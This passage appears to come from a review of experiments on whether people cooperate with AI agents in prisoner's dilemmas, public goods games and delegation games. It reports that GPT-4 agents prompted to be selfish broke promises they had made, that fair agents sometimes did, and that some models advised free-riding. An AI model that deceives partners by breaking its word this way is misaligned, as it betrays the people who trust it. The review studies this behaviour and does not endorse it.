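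The agents in this experiment played on behalf of humans, so defecting against one took money from a person. Unless participants forgot about that person, their excuse for defecting can't have been only that a machine has no use for money. The result is discouraging for the owner of an unconditionally kind agent, because exploiters can learn from the agent's reputation for kindness that defecting is safe.

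Other experiments suggest that people distrust artificial partners. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found in a large online experiment that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. According to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), the participants expected ChatGPT to be self-serving. Greed can't explain why they also cooperated less in a Stag Hunt, where nobody can gain by betraying a cooperator.

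These findings are not entirely consistent. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a penalty only in repeated games, while much of the earlier evidence comes from games played once. The machines also ranged from simple programs to ChatGPT, and people may reasonably expect different things from them.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, compared three designs. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 70 points each, and two defectors got 40 each. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Since nobody met the same partner twice, a payoff maximiser would always have defected.

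Before each decision, the partners sent each other two messages. Half of the participants knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that their partners could be either. In each half, a quarter played with other people and the rest with one of three types of agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and differed only in a few sentences of their prompts.

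The table gives results for participants who knew what their partners were. The last column shows how far people's average cooperation rate fell below the rate with human partners, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Agent | What the prompt told it to care about | How it behaved | Shortfall in people's cooperation |
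|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Only its own payoff | Mostly defected and often broke promises | 0.97 |
| **Cooperative** | Its own payoff and its partner's | Almost always cooperated and kept its promises | 0.52 |
| **Fair** | Its own payoff first, but also fairness and its partner's payoff and feelings | Mostly cooperated but sometimes broke promises | 0.11 |

Only the fair agents came close to human partners. Their shortfall was not statistically significant, but with 144 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage over humans to a shortfall of about a third of a standard deviation. The pattern was similar among participants who didn't know what their partners were.

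All three types of agent often got people to agree to cooperate. The selfish agents reached agreements about as often as pairs of people did, so they didn't fail because they were unpersuasive. They then broke many of these agreements, and people learned over the ten rounds to expect it.

People evidently exploited the cooperative agents. They rated these agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, yet broke promises to them more often than to the fair agents. Wang and colleagues also paid participants for correctly guessing how much the others in their situation had cooperated. Among people playing with cooperative agents, some expected the others to return the kindness, while some expected them to take advantage of it. People playing with fair agents gave the highest estimates, even higher than those of people playing with each other.

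These estimates predicted people's cooperation better than any of their other answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fair agents established a norm of cooperation. That is plausible, but participants gave the estimates after the games and may have assumed that others had behaved as they had. Asking for the estimates beforehand, or telling some participants that others had cooperated, would be a better test.

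The study measured how much people cooperated, which differs from how well an agent served its owner. An agent that always defects earns 80 points from a cooperator and 40 from a defector, so it averages 48 if people cooperate with it 20% of the time. An agent that always cooperates earns 70 from a cooperator and 10 from a defector, so it does better only if people cooperate with it more than 63% of the time. An owner who cares only about points could still prefer the selfish design in one-off encounters.

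Each participant also met only one type of agent. When types are mixed, a selfish agent that people can't tell apart from the fair ones could profit from the trust the fair ones have built, like the mimics in Gauthier's and Frank's models.

### Do broken promises help?

Wang and colleagues plotted each participant's cooperation rate against how often that participant's artificial partners had broken their promises. The fitted curve rises, then falls, then levels off. According to the published coefficients, it peaks when agents break about 18% of their promises and reaches its lowest point at about 90%.

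The curve combines all three types of agent, so its left end consists mainly of people who met cooperative agents, its middle of people who met fair agents and its right end of people who met selfish ones. The rise may therefore reflect any difference between cooperative and fair agents, including the different messages they sent and the fair agents' more frequent agreements with people. The curve doesn't support the conclusion that an agent should betray one partner in six to earn people's respect.

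The agents, not the researchers, decided when to break a promise, after reading their partner's messages and reviewing earlier rounds. Experts who read the fair agents' reasoning thought these agents defected mostly to avoid being exploited or ending up with an unequal result. Their broken promises may thus be a by-product of caution towards partners who seemed unreliable. To find out whether breaking promises itself helps, researchers would have to give every agent the same messages and break a randomly chosen share of its promises.

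Wang and colleagues' explanation, that fair agents are willing to cooperate but stop when others don't, is more convincing. An agent can do this without breaking its word by promising to cooperate only if its partner does. But in a game with simultaneous moves, it can't check whether the partner has kept the agreement before it acts, so it has to rely on its judgement of the messages.

Agents prompted to be "fair" can behave differently depending on the underlying model. When Wang and colleagues ran simulations with other models, fair agents based on GPT-4 cooperated more and broke fewer promises than those based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer who changed the underlying model would have to test the agent with people again.

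### Talking to a partner in a repeated game

A newer experiment, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), found no machine penalty when people could talk to the machine. In it, 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each round was followed by another with 80% probability. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points and mutual defection 17. A player who defected against a cooperator got 37, and the cooperator got nothing. Most participants knowingly played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

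| Partner | Conversation | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | None | 49% | 45% |
| **GPT-5.2** | Before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| **GPT-5.2** | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| **Another person** | Before every round | About 77% | 69% |

A single conversation raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 began by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games whether or not it could talk, so the change came from the people. Without a conversation, they could not know what it would do, and an estimated 40% of them always defected. Conversation seems to have worked mainly by removing their fear that GPT-5.2 would defect.

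Greed was a weaker motive here than in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because the partners met again. GPT-5.2 played roughly like tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, a player can expect a total of 150 points from always cooperating, 105 from always defecting and 103 from alternating between cooperation and defection. A selfish person who understood the agent's strategy would therefore have cooperated.

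This helps explain why people treated a mostly cooperative machine well in one experiment and took advantage of one in the other. An agent that cooperates with a stranger in a single encounter depends on the stranger's goodwill. In a long relationship, it can make exploitation unprofitable by cooperating first and then reciprocating, as Axelrod advised after his tournaments.

People treated the machine differently in one respect. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best accounted for each group's choices when people could talk before every round. With human partners, 40% of people fitted tit-for-tat and 15% fitted unconditional cooperation. With GPT-5.2, none fitted tit-for-tat and 40% fitted unconditional cooperation. But these two strategies produce the same choices when the partner never defects, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so some of the people who fitted unconditional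 cooperation might have retaliated if it had.

The machine's small advantage over human partners is also uncertain. The people who talked to GPT-5.2 and those who talked to each other played at different universities, and conversations with the machine could last three times as long. The difference in people's own cooperation was only borderline significant and faded in the last three games. The 35-point effect of conversation also comes from comparing groups at different universities, but that is unlikely to explain such a large effect. No group of people played each other without talking, so the study can't show whether silence alone would have produced a penalty.

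An artificial partner may not need to converse fluently for people to cooperate with it. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2018 experiment by Crandall and colleagues in which an algorithm with a set of pre-written messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, to nearly the level found between people.

People also seem to adjust to a machine that openly maximises profit. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with algorithms that either mimicked humans or maximised profit. A game-theoretic threshold, based on the payoffs and the chance of meeting again, predicted people's cooperation better when the algorithm maximised profit than when it mimicked humans. People can thus be led to cooperate with a payoff maximiser if the incentives are strong enough, but they are unlikely to show it much goodwill otherwise.

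### Emotional displays

If people exploit machines because they feel little guilt about it, they might exploit a machine less when it appears to have feelings, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which emotional expressions and human-like faces had little effect on cooperation. But *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by de Melo and Terada in which people cooperated as much with machines that expressed emotions as with other humans.

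The kind of display may explain the difference. One study that Wang and colleagues cite tested only negative displays by robots. People can infer what a machine is trying to achieve from an expression that depends on what has just happened, such as regret after exploiting a partner, but not from a face that merely looks human. Even informative expressions probably matter less than conduct, as they did for the people de Melo and colleagues compared with their language models.

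Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with humans, even though they rated the agents as less able to feel. They rated the fair agents and humans as similarly able to act and take responsibility. They rated the cooperative agents as better able to do so than humans, and cooperated with them less.

None of these experiments tests a fully emotion-based agent, because the people in them responded only to the agents' displays or behaviour. An agent with an internal anger variable would presumably benefit in the same way as the fair agents did, by withdrawing cooperation from people who exploited it, whether or not its face showed anger.

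### One machine among several people

Most of the experiments above involve pairs, but in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, three people and a bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player had 100 tokens, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.5 before sharing them equally. Some groups believed that the fourth player was a human and others knew that it was an AI. In both cases, the bot either contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average.

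The researchers predicted a machine penalty but did not find one. Among the 236 people in the final sample, those in groups with a known AI contributed on average 0.4 tokens less than the others. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they also tested whether the difference was small enough to ignore, and could rule out an effect of more than 5 tokens in either direction. People gave more when they or the rest of their group had given more in the previous round. In both kinds of group, contributions started at around 40 to 50 tokens and slowly declined.

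This may be because people learned only the group's total after each round, not what each player had given. A total of 160 could mean that everyone gave 40, that the AI gave 100 and each person 20, or that the AI gave nothing and each person about 53. Since people couldn't tell what the AI had done, they couldn't punish, reward or exploit it in particular.

For the same reason, contributions did not differ significantly between groups with a bot that gave everything and groups with one that gave nothing. If people can't see what the bot gives, they can't follow a generous bot's example or notice a selfish one. Under such conditions, a designer can't expect a fair agent to get the kind of response it got in pairs.

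Another likely reason is that two of each person's three partners were human, so anyone who kept money back to exploit the AI also took it from those two people. After the group game, participants played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of their group, and their cooperation again did not depend on whether the group had contained a known AI.

The result might change if machines were in the majority. An experiment by Makovi and colleagues did find a penalty when people believed that all their partners were machines. Letting players punish each other increased cooperation but didn't remove the penalty, while letting them both reward and punish each other removed it. An agent that enforces a norm may therefore need to reward people as well as fine them.

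### When other people may consult AI

People may also change their behaviour when every player is human but some have help from AI. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied people who were not allowed to consult AI. Of these, 81 knew that the same rule applied to everyone, while 80 knew that some members of their group might be allowed to use it.

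Everyone played two games once each, in groups of four. In the public goods game, each player had 20 tokens, and each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member. In the weakest-link game, each player had 20 hours to divide between a private project and a shared one. The shared project paid everyone 1.6 for each hour put in by the member who gave least.

| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
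|---|---|---|
| **Contribution to the public good, out of 20** | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| **Hours given in the weakest-link game, out of 20** | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| **Contribution they thought others would call appropriate** | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| **Contribution they expected from others** | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| **Closeness to the other members, from 1 to 11** | 6.2 | 5.0 |

The mere possibility of AI use cut contributions to the public good by 22%. The result is only narrowly statistically significant, so it needs repeating. The lower effort in the weakest-link game surprised Atella-Suri and Kube, who had expected people to think that AI would help others find the best outcome. If all four players give 20 hours, each earns 32, and anyone who gives less earns less. Since nobody can profit by free-riding, people must have given fewer hours because they doubted the others would give enough.

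Participants' willingness to reciprocate changed little. When they stated what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, 73% of the first group and 80% of the second gave more when others gave more, although the second group responded somewhat less strongly. Complete free-riders made up 12% of the first group and 13% of the second. The possibility of AI use seems to have changed what people thought was expected of them more than whether they reciprocated or free-rode.

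Whether the participants' suspicion was justified depends on the model. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on the public goods game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times and recommended contributing everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no effort 81 times and Gemini recommended full effort 95 times. Selfish advice can therefore hurt a group both through the people who follow it and through those who hold back because they suspect that others will follow it.

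This suspicion makes the lack of a penalty in the mixed groups of people and bots more striking. In those groups, exactly one player was an AI and everyone saw the totals for ten rounds. Here, any of the other three players might have been using AI, and people decided without feedback. Either difference could matter, but feedback alone can't explain the contrast, because contributions in the mixed groups were already similar at the start.

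### Choosing an agent to play in one's place

People can also choose an agent's design and let it play for them. Domingos and colleagues tested this in the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models, with a 90% risk of losing everything if the group missed its target.

In one version, each person chose one of five programs. Three gave a fixed amount of 0, 2 or 4 units in every round. A "compensator" gave only if the other five had contributed a total of 10 or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent gave only if they had contributed 10 or more. In another version, people set their program's rules by choosing a threshold and the amounts to give when the others' total was above, at or below it. Nobody could change their program once the game had started.

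| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 12 | 67% |
| **Agents chosen from a list** | 15 | 87% |
| **Agents that people had customised** | 8 | 88% |
| **Three people and three customised agents** | 16 | 69% |

Participants most often chose the program that always gave 2, the fair share, and the compensator. Fewer chose the program that never gave, and more chose the reciprocal program and the one that always gave 4, than Domingos and colleagues expected from people's own play. Most participants said they wanted the group to succeed.

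Choosing a program in advance resembles the commitment that Gauthier and Frank had in mind. People who play round by round can be tempted to skip a payment, or may get angry and stop giving when others stop. Choosing a program makes them consider the whole game at once and prevents them from acting on either impulse later. Domingos and colleagues suggest that this, together with less fear of betrayal, explains why the agents did better.

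There were too few groups to be confident that they did. If two more of the twelve human groups had reached the target, the difference would almost have disappeared. Delegation also does not always make people more cooperative. Domingos and colleagues cite negotiation experiments in which people designed agents that behaved more like payoff maximisers than people do when they negotiate in person. Yasseri and colleagues add that delegation can make dishonesty easier, because a machine may carry out instructions that a human would refuse.

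Most participants would also prefer to play for themselves next time, even though the agents got better results. More were willing to delegate again if they had customised their agent, perhaps because people accept a commitment more easily when they have written its terms.

The last row of the table gives the results for groups that mixed people and agents. The agents came from groups that had succeeded in the customised version, and the people knew that some players were agents but not which ones. The mixed groups did about as well as groups of people alone. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. Even in those that succeeded, where the agents gave about 8% more than the people, nearly half of the people thought the humans had made the greater effort.

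People blamed the artificial agents for failures that the agents hadn't caused. Labelling each player would let a fair agent get credit for what it gave, but would also let people single it out for exploitation.
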